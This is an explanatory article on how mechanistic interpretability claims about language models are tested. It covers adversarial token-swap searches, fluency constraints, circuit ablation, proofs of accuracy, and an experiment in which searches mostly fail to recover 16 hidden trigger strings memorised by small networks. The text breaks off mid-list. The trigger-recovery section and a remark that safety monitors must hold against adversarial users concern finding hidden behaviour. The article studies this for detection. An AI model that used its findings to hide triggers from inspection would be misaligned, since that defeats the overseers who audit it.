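# Naturalness constraints on adversarial inputs to language models

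## What a mechanism claim says and how a search for counterexamples is restricted

A naturalness constraint is a rule that keeps an automatic search for prompts close to text that people would write. Researchers use these constraints when they test explanations of language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which computations happen inside a model. Examples are "this neuron responds to years" and "these components copy a name". If an explanation is wrong, it should fail on some prompt, and a computer can try far more prompts than a person can. But the prompt it finds is often unreadable. Whether a failure on an unreadable prompt counts against the explanation depends on which inputs its author meant it to cover, and authors often do not say.

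### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, it computes lists of numbers for each token, called activations. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers transform the numbers at each position separately. A neuron is a unit whose activation is a single number. Activations change with the prompt, but the model's weights, or parameters, stay fixed after training.

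Early interpretability work often tried to explain single neurons (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). But a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers turned to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as "text in French". What the direction means always has to be established separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature by its geometry alone and use experiments to determine whether it means anything.

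Candidate features mostly come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the model's activations at one place accurately while using only a few of its many features. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder approximates $x$ as $\hat{x} = W_{dec} f(x) + b_{dec}$. Hu and colleagues caution that the resulting features are only one of several possible ways to divide up the same activity.

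A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of an MLP sublayer and must produce that sublayer's output, according to the model page for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that this is harder because the transcoder never receives its target and has to approximate the computation that produces it, whereas an autoencoder is given the vector it has to rebuild. Paulo (2025) similarly criticizes sparse autoencoders for compressing activations without modeling what the component does. A transcoder feature is therefore the more natural starting point for a claim about what a layer computes. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released sparse autoencoders and a variant of the transcoder for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

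A circuit is a subset of the model's parts that is supposedly enough to produce one behavior. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe finding circuits as a search for sparse subgraphs of the model. The usual check is ablation, switching off or replacing part of the network to see what changes. Hu and colleagues stress that ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does.

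### The four parts of a claim

A mechanism claim states that a named part of a network computes a described function on some set of inputs. Written out in full, it names the component, the function ascribed to it, the scope (the set of inputs on which the claim is meant to hold) and the error allowed. If $c(x)$ is what the component does on input $x$, $g(x)$ is what the claim says it does, and $D$ is a distribution over the scope, the claim reads

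$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,c(x) \neq g(x)\,] \le \varepsilon$$

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest published match. It treats the network as a program and its explanation as a second, readable program with the same number of steps. The explanation is $\varepsilon$-accurate if the two programs agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, at the output and at each step in between, and if swapping a step of the explanation into the network rarely changes the answer. This definition depends on how one divides the network into steps and which input distribution one chooses. Two researchers who assume different distributions are therefore making different claims, even if they state them in the same words.

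A labeled neuron is a simpler example. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as the claim that, within a test set, the neuron activates on all the strings the label describes and on no others. The test set might contain "2001", "pizza" and "$5.75". They tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all from the small group that GPT-4 had scored highest. The neurons activated on 64% of the strings their labels described, and the labels described only half of the strings that activated the neurons.

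Scope is the easiest of the four parts to leave out. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and concluded that readers could take about half of the claims to say more than the experiments support. They judged many claims by the usual reading of verbs like "encodes", so this figure counts possible overstatements. One recurring pattern was a result from a single distribution of prompts, worded as if it held more broadly. A correct label can also leave out scope. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the features that fire on the same content in Serbian, in both Cyrillic and Latin script, in Russian, and in reworded form. If a label names only the topic, readers can't tell which of these versions it covers.

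*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), like much of the field, calls for mechanistic explanations to be falsifiable, so the scope of a claim matters for testing. An author who never specified the scope can dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that the claim did not cover that sort of input.

A counterexample is an input within the claim's scope on which the component doesn't behave as claimed. If the claim allows no exceptions, one counterexample refutes it. If the claim allows errors on 1% of inputs, one counterexample shows only that the error rate is above zero, and a hundred found by deliberate search show little more, because the search selects for errors. Refuting such a claim requires measuring the error rate on inputs drawn from the scope.

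Claims about rates are hard to test when the true rate is close to the threshold. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a claim as a statement that some quantity exceeds a threshold, for instance that some small set of attention heads carries the answer to a task in more than 90% of cases. When the best set fell just short of the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported the claim 38% of the time.

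### Scope and the inputs a search can reach

A search also has a set of inputs, the ones its rules permit, and this set may not match the claim's scope. Suppose someone claims that, in any English text that people write, a neuron always responds to the years 2000 to 2003 and never to anything else, and the search discards every prompt that a language model predicts poorly.

If the search finds "She was born in 1987 and moved to Leeds" and the neuron fires on "1987", the claim is false. The claim covers this kind of text, and the search was allowed to find it. Suppose the neuron also fires on part numbers in a spare-parts catalog. The claim covers these inputs too, because people write catalogs, but part numbers are nearly unpredictable, so the search rejects them and fails to refute the false claim.

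Looser rules can instead lead to a spurious refutation. The search may return a jumble of brackets, half-words and Cyrillic letters on which the neuron fires strongly, but the claim was about English text that people write. If the rules also excluded such jumbles, the neuron's response to them would not affect the test.

Tightening the rules on counterexamples removes spurious refutations but also protects more false claims, so how strict the rules should be depends only on the claim's scope. A false claim can also survive because its counterexamples are rare. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score for a label was based on ten text samples, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. If one sample in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random samples exposes the mistake is about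 one in 2,000.

The scope of a mechanism claim can include gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, point out that real inputs often differ from training text, sometimes because a user is trying to make the system misbehave. A claim that supports a safety monitor has to hold on any input such a user enters. Researchers derive some claims mainly from a network's weights, for instance by parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler pieces, rather than from the network's activity on a sample of text. Since there is no sample to suggest a limit, a reader may reasonably assume that these claims cover every possible token sequence unless the author says otherwise.

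### Token-swap search

The standard way to search for an informative prompt is to change one token at a time and keep the changes that help. Trying every change would take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 single-token variants, and each would need its own run of the model. *HotFlip* (2017), which aimed to fool text classifiers, introduced the shortcut that later methods share, using a gradient to estimate which swaps are promising. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that one backward pass through the network replaces a separate forward pass for each possible swap.

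The shortcut needs a way to take a gradient with respect to a token, which is a discrete thing. Each token is therefore written as a one-hot vector, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. If $f$ is the activation to maximize and $x_{i,v}$ is the entry for vocabulary item $v$ at position $i$, the estimated gain from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is

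$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

To maximize a neuron or a feature, a search then runs as follows. The numbers are the settings of Thompson and colleagues.

1. Start from a prompt of fixed length, here 12 random tokens.
2. Run the model, record the activation, and compute the gradient for every vocabulary item at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients.
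4. Make 32 candidates, each of which differs from the current prompt in a single token drawn from the shortlist.
5. Run the model on all the candidates to measure their real activations, and keep the best.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds.

The gradient is used only to propose swaps. Step 5 selects among them by measured activation, so the high activations it finds are real, but the gradient can miss good swaps. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, replayed recorded searches for 50 sparse autoencoder features and generated fresh candidates at each stage. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranked shortlist, although the largest gains clustered near the top. Results also varied by chance. On a set of features weighted toward hard cases, repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically ended 0.20 apart, where 1 is the highest activation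 that the feature reached in a large sample of ordinary text. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Maximizing an activation also tests only half of a claim like "this neuron fires on all years and on nothing else". It can turn up a prompt that activates the neuron strongly without containing a year, which refutes "nothing else". Refuting "all" requires minimizing the activation over prompts that contain a year, to find one that leaves the neuron inactive.

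None of the six steps favors readable text, and readable prompts make up a tiny share of all token sequences, so a search guided only by the activation usually produces unreadable ones. One optimized prompt from Thompson and colleagues, for a neuron in an early layer of the model Pythia-12B, reads "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent". Cardoso and colleagues describe the usual output as a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

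### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Most attempts to keep the search readable rely on a language model's own probabilities. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities,

$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Perplexity is $e^{H}$. Higher values of either mean less predictable text.

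If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 3.00 and 2.30. The cross-entropy is the average of these, 2.30, and the perplexity is 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If only the third probability falls, to 0.00001, the cross-entropy rises to 4.43 and the perplexity to 84. In a text of 100 tokens, the same change adds only 0.085 to the cross-entropy and raises perplexity by about 9%, so the average can hide one very unlikely token in a long prompt.

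The same problem affects short prompts. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treat a prompt below 6 as within the range of ordinary text. In a 12-token prompt, lowering one token's probability from 0.05 to 0.00001 adds 0.71 to the cross-entropy. A prompt that starts at 3.7 could contain three such tokens and still be under the limit, at 5.83. In practice three is probably too many, because a strange token usually makes its neighbors harder to predict too. The mean also changes with the length of the text, so a limit chosen for 12 tokens does not carry over to 100.

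### The restrictions and what they measure

An unrestricted search covers every token sequence of the permitted length, which suits a claim about all those sequences. It can even return sequences that nobody could type, because the tokenizer would split the same characters into different tokens.

A fluency penalty subtracts a weighted cross-entropy from the quantity the search maximizes, so the score becomes $f(t) - \lambda H(t)$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero restores the unrestricted search. The penalty lowers the score of unpredictable text but doesn't exclude any of it. Suppose one prompt has activation 8 and cross-entropy 6, and another has activation 5 and cross-entropy 4. The first scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (2 against 1), but the second scores higher at $\lambda = 2$ (−3 against −4). Activation scales differ between features, so the same $\lambda$ can be strict for one feature and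 trivial for another. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by running a range of weights at once, in a method called evolutionary prompt optimization. Cardoso and colleagues let the user set a threshold below which text is not penalized.

A fluency window discards every prompt whose cross-entropy falls outside a fixed range. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for prompt searches, uses a range of 3 to 9. It has a lower limit because very low values often come from prompts that repeat the same word. The limits were chosen to match human-written text, but 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100 and, on the figures of Thompson and colleagues, would lie almost five standard deviations above the mean. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompt lengths and scoring models. Even so, a very odd prompt can pass this window.

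Both rules inherit the faults of cross-entropy. Graham and colleagues note that it favors generic sentences and repetition, and that it depends on which model does the scoring. A model can assign low probability to a misspelling that thousands of people make every day, or to a password, a surname or a line from a log file. It assigns high probability to a sentence repeated twenty times, though few people would write that.

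Another approach restricts the candidates earlier, by drawing proposals from a language model's predictions instead of letting the gradient propose any token in the vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues build starting prompts by adding tokens that are likely under the model and keeping the prompts that produce the highest activation. Later they mix such proposals with gradient swaps. Graham and colleagues use models to rewrite larger parts of the prompt. In one variant, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In another, the search freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and a model that uses the context on both sides of a gap rewrites the rest. These methods ensure that each proposal was likely under some model when it was made. But the search keeps the few proposals that raise the activation, round after round, so the final prompt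 may be much stranger than a typical sample. An ordinary language model also predicts from left to right, so a word it inserts mid-sentence fits the text before it but may clash with the text after it.

An edit budget starts from an existing text and limits how many tokens may change, or what may replace them. *OutFlip* (2021) adds two constraints to the HotFlip search that keep the altered sentence close to the original in meaning. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies fixed kinds of edits to prompts, including word substitution and added punctuation, and records which features change. Because the budget measures distance from one text, it can allow a single word swap that turns a good sentence into nonsense, yet exclude an ordinary sentence on another subject. Searches with tight budgets also find little. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in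 Texts* (2019) notes that HotFlip produced only a few successful examples when strict constraints limited it to one or two swaps.

The last option is to ask people. Graham and colleagues had five annotators rate the fluency of 80 altered sentences from 0 to 5, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. This is good evidence that cross-entropy measures how fluent a sentence seems, at least for short stories. However, the sentences came from four methods of very different quality, so a high correlation was easier to get than it would be among sentences that all look passable. The question put to raters also matters. In the study by Cardoso and colleagues, three raters judged whether they could recognize a feature's pattern in a prompt, which can be possible even when the prompt is unreadable as a sentence.

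Even a careful fluency rating doesn't measure how likely someone is to write the text. "The bishop lent my dentist a purple canoe" is flawless English, but probably nobody had a reason to write it. A raw error message looks like noise to most readers, yet it often appears in real prompts. Measuring how often people write something would require counting it in a record of what they write, and the count would be zero for most prompts that a search produces, whether or not they are sensible.

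## Task templates and toy networks: claims whose inputs are listed in advance

Some mechanism claims list in advance the inputs they cover, so nobody has to judge whether a prompt is natural. The list might be a sentence template with a fixed set of words for each blank, or every sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63. A failure on any listed input counts against the claim, however odd the input looks. But the list may be too long to check in full, and for circuits the size of a failure depends on how one measures it.

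### Three circuits on their own templates

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on prompts from the templates they were supposed to explain. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, should complete prompts such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the recipient, "Tiffany". The greater-than circuit, in the same model, should complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer model, should supply the next parameter name in a half-finished description of a Python function.

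To see what a circuit does alone, one has to silence the rest of the model. Resample ablation does this by replacing the signals on every connection outside the circuit with signals from a different prompt:

1. Run the model on a prompt $x$ and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it on a second, "corrupted" prompt $\tilde{x}$ and store the output of every component.
3. Run it on $x$ again. Wherever component A feeds component B through a connection outside the circuit, subtract A's output from B's input and add A's stored output from $\tilde{x}$.
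4. Compare the new probabilities with those from step 1.

If the circuit does the whole job, the swapped signals should make little difference. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_v M(v) \ln \frac{M(v)}{C(v)}$$

where $M(v)$ and $C(v)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token $v$. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the model is certain of one answer, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the circuit's probability for that answer. A divergence of 0.59 then corresponds to a probability of 0.55, and 8.83 to about 0.00015.

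Earlier work had mostly reported averages. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, combined them into a million pairs and looked at the worst pairs. They also ran a milder test that kept the pairing rules of the original datasets. Under the rules for IOI, the corrupted prompt has the same place and object as the original, and only the names differ.

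| Circuit | Any pairing: average | Any pairing: worst | Original pairing: average | Original pairing: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Even in the milder test, the IOI circuit's worst divergence was 15 times its average. In one of the failing prompts, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The full model's top answer for the recipient was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob". This ordinary prompt refutes the claim that the circuit reproduces the model on every prompt in the template, although a claim about the average could still be true.

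The failures with free pairing look different. For the prompt about Tiffany and Sean, the circuit's top answer was "them", which fits the corrupted prompt, "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". Information from the corrupted prompt had evidently reached the output through connections outside the circuit. The docstring circuit failed similarly. Seven of its ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and each time the circuit's top answer was "file", which the original function did not contain.

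uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly with romantic objects. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and grouping all million pairs by object also put these two among the worst. But the other four involve a basketball, and the template contains only eight objects, so the romantic reading is a guess.

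The greater-than circuit performed best. In its worst cases, the prompt has a late year such as 1694, which leaves few correct endings, and the corrupted prompt has a year ending in 01, which allows almost any. If the model spread its probability evenly over 95 to 99 and the circuit over 02 to 99, the divergence would be $\ln(98/5)$, or 2.98. Any leak from the corrupted prompt therefore increases the divergence most for late years. Even so, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

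### What a random sample can establish

These tests drew prompts at random and did not search for bad ones. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how far such a sample can be trusted. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence over the whole template. Sort the results of $n$ independent draws and take as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$ the value a little above the $p$ mark, with a safety margin $\varepsilon$. The probability that this estimate is high enough is

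$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)\,n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution: the chance that at most the stated number of draws fall below the true percentile.

In the simplest case, the estimate is the largest value seen. It is too low only if all $n$ draws fall below the percentile, which has probability $p^n$, so the formula reduces to $1 - p^n$. For the 99th percentile, $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05, so after 299 random prompts there is a 95% chance that at most 1% of the template's prompts are worse than the worst one seen.

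The largest value is usually far above the percentile. With 1,049 prompts, one can use the value at the 99.5% mark instead and keep the same confidence. The million pairs in the free-pairing test are not independent because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the authors suggest counting them as only 1,000 draws.

The formula limits how common the worst cases are, but not how bad they are. A circuit could fail completely on one prompt in 10,000, and 299 draws would miss this 97% of the time. A single failure in the sample would refute a claim about every prompt, but a sample without failures doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

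### How the test changes the claim

Allowing any pairing raised the IOI circuit's average divergence from 0.59 to 5.15, although the circuit and the kind of prompt stayed the same. The scope of a circuit claim therefore has to include both the prompts and the signals used in place of the rest of the model.

Faithfulness, the score for agreement between circuit and model, depends on several more such choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied these choices for the same IOI circuit. The circuit's discoverers had replaced the outputs of whole components with averages and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signals on individual connections with averages, at the token positions named in the circuit, the median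 score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more sharply than the full model did. This version matches the published description of the circuit best. Using signals from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores.

Scores for the same method also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a good average was partly the result of very high and very low scores canceling out.

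Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps to define the task. If the rest of the model is set to zero, the circuit has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. If the rest is replaced with averages over similar prompts, the circuit only has to predict which name, because the averages already carry the information that a name is due. A prompt on which the circuit fails with the rest set to zero may therefore not be a counterexample to a claim about the task defined by using averages.

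Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size and defined the better one as the one whose answers more often matched the full model's on unseen prompts. For circuits found by four automatic discovery methods, the score based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute this to the fact that replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which then compute under abnormal conditions. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 selected wrong choices. However, their test of which circuit is better also uses resample ablation, so it is still partly subject to the same problem.

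In the same study, the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of test prompts. The divergences in the table can still be large because a circuit can share the model's top answer but distribute the remaining probability differently. The test set was also small. By the formula above, 100 random prompts have only a 63% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%.

So a large divergence has at least two possible causes. The circuit may lack a part that the model uses on that prompt, or the foreign signals may have disturbed parts that normally work. In either case, the claim that the circuit suffices under that ablation is false, but only the first counts against the circuit as an account of how the undisturbed model finds the answer. The worst-case tables can't distinguish the two causes.

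Researchers also differ in which connections they keep when they test a circuit. Many keep every outgoing connection of any component that appears in it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept only the listed connections, on a task where the model continues a sequence it has already seen. They found that keeping every outgoing connection had inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also extracted separate circuits for rare and common tokens. The two circuits had different connections, but each worked about equally well on the other group of tokens. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for a task without being *the* mechanism behind it.

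Even a template may cover less than the task's name suggests. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and extracted a circuit for each variant. Only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did. One circuit, for recalling which object is in a named box, scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The general claim that this circuit recalls the object is therefore false for that model, though the narrower claim that it recalls the first object still holds.

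Combining variants in one dataset does not solve this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and found a single circuit that was faithful to both, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task. Nearly all of the combined circuit's connections came from at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit that scores well on a broad list of inputs may therefore contain two separate mechanisms.

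### Proofs that cover every input

All these tests check samples of prompts or replacement signals. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead used proofs, for image classifiers. They gave the same input to the full network and the circuit, and used a verification program to bound the largest difference between the two outputs over a whole region of similar images. The proofs can also cover every replacement signal that such a region can produce. Circuits selected by sampling stopped matching the network under tiny changes to the image. Text does not vary continuously, so verifiers for language models have to work over discrete sets, such as lists of synonyms.

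For a very small language-like network, a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and running all of them gives an average accuracy of 99.92%.

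The researchers' explanation is that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to into the output. The sequence 49, 50, 49, 49 should therefore be hard, because the three 49s together draw almost as much attention as the 50.

To turn this explanation into a bound, they start from the weights. Multiplying the weight matrices together gives tables of how strongly each number attracts attention, how much it raises the score of each possible output, and what the last number contributes directly. These tables make it possible to check many sequences at once:

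1. Fix the largest number and the last number in the sequence, and let only one other value fill the remaining places. For 3, 50, 17, 8, this gives simpler sequences such as 3, 50, 3, 8 and 17, 50, 17, 8.
2. For each combination, use the tables to check whether the right answer wins, assuming the least favorable order.
3. If the right answer wins in all the simpler sequences that belong to an original one, it also wins in the original. Attention produces a weighted average, and mixing the 3 and the 17 can do no more harm than the worse of the two.
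4. Count every sequence that fails this check as an error. The remaining share is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

The number of combinations grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$, and the calculation reuses the tables instead of running the network each time. More aggressive proofs also simplify the tables. For example, they approximate the attention table by a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and assume the worst case for whatever the pattern leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It allows for the worst possible replacement for the unexplained parts, whereas resample ablation tries only a few.

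| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Simplified sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Further simplification | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder addition of errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Crude low-rank approximation of the direct contribution | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The reduction is greater for longer inputs. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, there are $2^{120}$ possible sequences, and running the model on all of them would take roughly $2^{148}$ operations. The second proof's method guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

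If a proof guarantees 70% accuracy for a network that is right 99.92% of the time, the remaining 30% is the share of inputs the proof could not verify, not the network's error rate. Part of this gap can arise because the explanation fits the network imperfectly. Gross and colleagues found that networks whose attention tables were closer to the single pattern received tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

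But some of the gap comes from the method of proof. Suppose the sum of two terms depends on a setting $y$. At $y = 0$ the terms are 10 and 0, and at $y = 1$ they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but adding the minimum of each term guarantees only 0. Grouping the parts that depend on $y$ avoids this loss and raises the bound in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%. A loose bound is therefore a reason to look for something missing from the explanation, but it does not refute the explanation.

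The method can also be used to compare rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier papers had explained such networks with different algorithms. Wu and colleagues test an explanation with a program that takes the explanation and the network's weights and computes a lower bound on accuracy, which must hold even if the explanation is wrong. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but not for the rest, and the check was three times faster than running every input. They could not get any useful bound from the earlier explanations. This favors the new explanation, although someone might still find a better proof based on an old one.

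Extending this to real language models is hard because worst-case errors multiply. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the error allowed after layer $l$ is

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can triple a difference, an error of 0.01 may grow to 0.81 after four layers, before adding anything new. Actual errors often partly cancel, but a proof cannot assume this without knowing why.

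*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers at once, instead of writing a new proof by hand for each model. The resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but useless for the full model. They also cover only performance on a dataset, not on every token sequence.

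The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. With *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC released a draft by Gabriel Wu that gives a heuristic explanation of the same largest-number network. Gross and colleagues also suggest estimating the typical effect of the unexplained parts instead of the worst one. This estimate could be much closer to the truth, but it would no longer rule out a counterexample.

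### Networks that memorize 16 secret strings

A search has the opposite weakness, because it can find a counterexample but cannot rule one out. In a 2026 experiment, researchers measured how often a search misses inputs they knew existed. They trained small MLP networks to give a high output on 16 secret 28-bit strings and a low output on every other 28-bit string. There are $2^{28}$ strings in total, about 268 million, so they could also run each network on all of them to check what it had learned.

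They then tried to recover the secrets without using the list. Some methods flipped one or two bits at a time and kept the changes that raised the output. Others used gradients, including a form of token-swap search, or read candidate strings from the weights of individual neurons and improved them by flipping bits. None of the searches required the strings to be readable. Each search could use about 2% of the computation needed to try every string. Random guessing with that budget would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets on average.

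The number of secrets recovered depended on the training data. When half of the examples were secrets and the other half random strings, the best method recovered at least 9.5 secrets on average, whatever the number of layers. When the training data also included near-misses, secrets with a few bits flipped that the network had to reject, the search still recovered all 16 secrets from one-layer networks with three of the four activation functions tested, and 12.75 with the fourth. It recovered between 0.25 and 4.25 from two-layer networks and between 0.25 and 2 from three-layer networks. For three of the four kinds of three-layer network, it was hardly better than guessing.

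Near-misses hinder these methods because a bit-by-bit search needs scores that rise as it gets closer to the secret, so that a string with three wrong bits scores higher than one with ten. A network that has learned to reject strings close to a secret scores them little or no higher than distant ones. The simple bit-flipping methods did best, and token-swap search was consistently weaker.

Suppose someone had read the weights of a three-layer network and claimed that no 28-bit string produces a high output. The claim would be false, because 16 strings do. Yet most searches would have found none of them, and a researcher could easily have taken this as confirmation. Random sampling at the usual scale does no better. A sample of 299 strings has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of including one of the 16, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 50 million draws.

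An accuracy bound would not be enough either. A network that rejected every string would be right on 99.99999% of them, so even a proof of near-perfect accuracy over all strings could leave out the secrets. The proof has to show that the output stays below some level on every string. For the same reason, the 95.3% guarantee for the largest-number networks can't confirm a claim that allows no exceptions.

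The researchers also trained a second network to predict the secrets directly from the weights. For three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, its 16 best guesses contained 1.82 of the secrets on average. The best search, which started from the weights of the first layer, found 1.68, and the others found almost none. The weights determine the network's output on every string, so they must determine the secrets, but neither method could extract most of the secrets.

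Running every string through the 28-bit networks gave a definite answer. In the two-layer and three-layer networks trained on near-misses, no string outside the 16 secrets scored as high as the weakest secret. This confirms that those networks respond at that level only to the 16 secrets. Failed searches could not have confirmed this, however many were run. A 64-bit network has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible input strings, too many to run, so the same claim would need a proof.

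## The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B: search with a fluency penalty

A full-size language model has too many possible inputs to list, so a search for counterexamples needs another way to stay near the text a claim is about. Thompson and colleagues published the first successful method for doing this while maximizing the activation of a component inside a language model. They tried it on Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, and looked closely at one neuron that seemed to respond to phrases like "for example". Whether their prompts support that description depends on how strongly the neuron has to fire and how odd a prompt is allowed to be.

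*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) had already used a fluency penalty for another purpose, searching for short prompts that would help GPT-2 tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Without the penalty, the search found a jumbled prompt with a perplexity above a million. Adding the penalty produced "Kubrick, 'The Shining", with a perplexity of 13, and accuracy hardly changed (87.5% against 87.6%). When the search targets a neuron, making the text more readable usually lowers the activation, so the search has to balance the two.

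### Eight prompts at once

Evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, maximizes activation minus weighted cross-entropy:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

It keeps eight prompts, each with its own $\lambda$. The weights run from 0.1 to 10, and each is about 1.9 times the one before. Starting from random prompts, the search repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, make 32 "children" by single-token swaps, as in ordinary token-swap search but with a gradient that includes the penalty.
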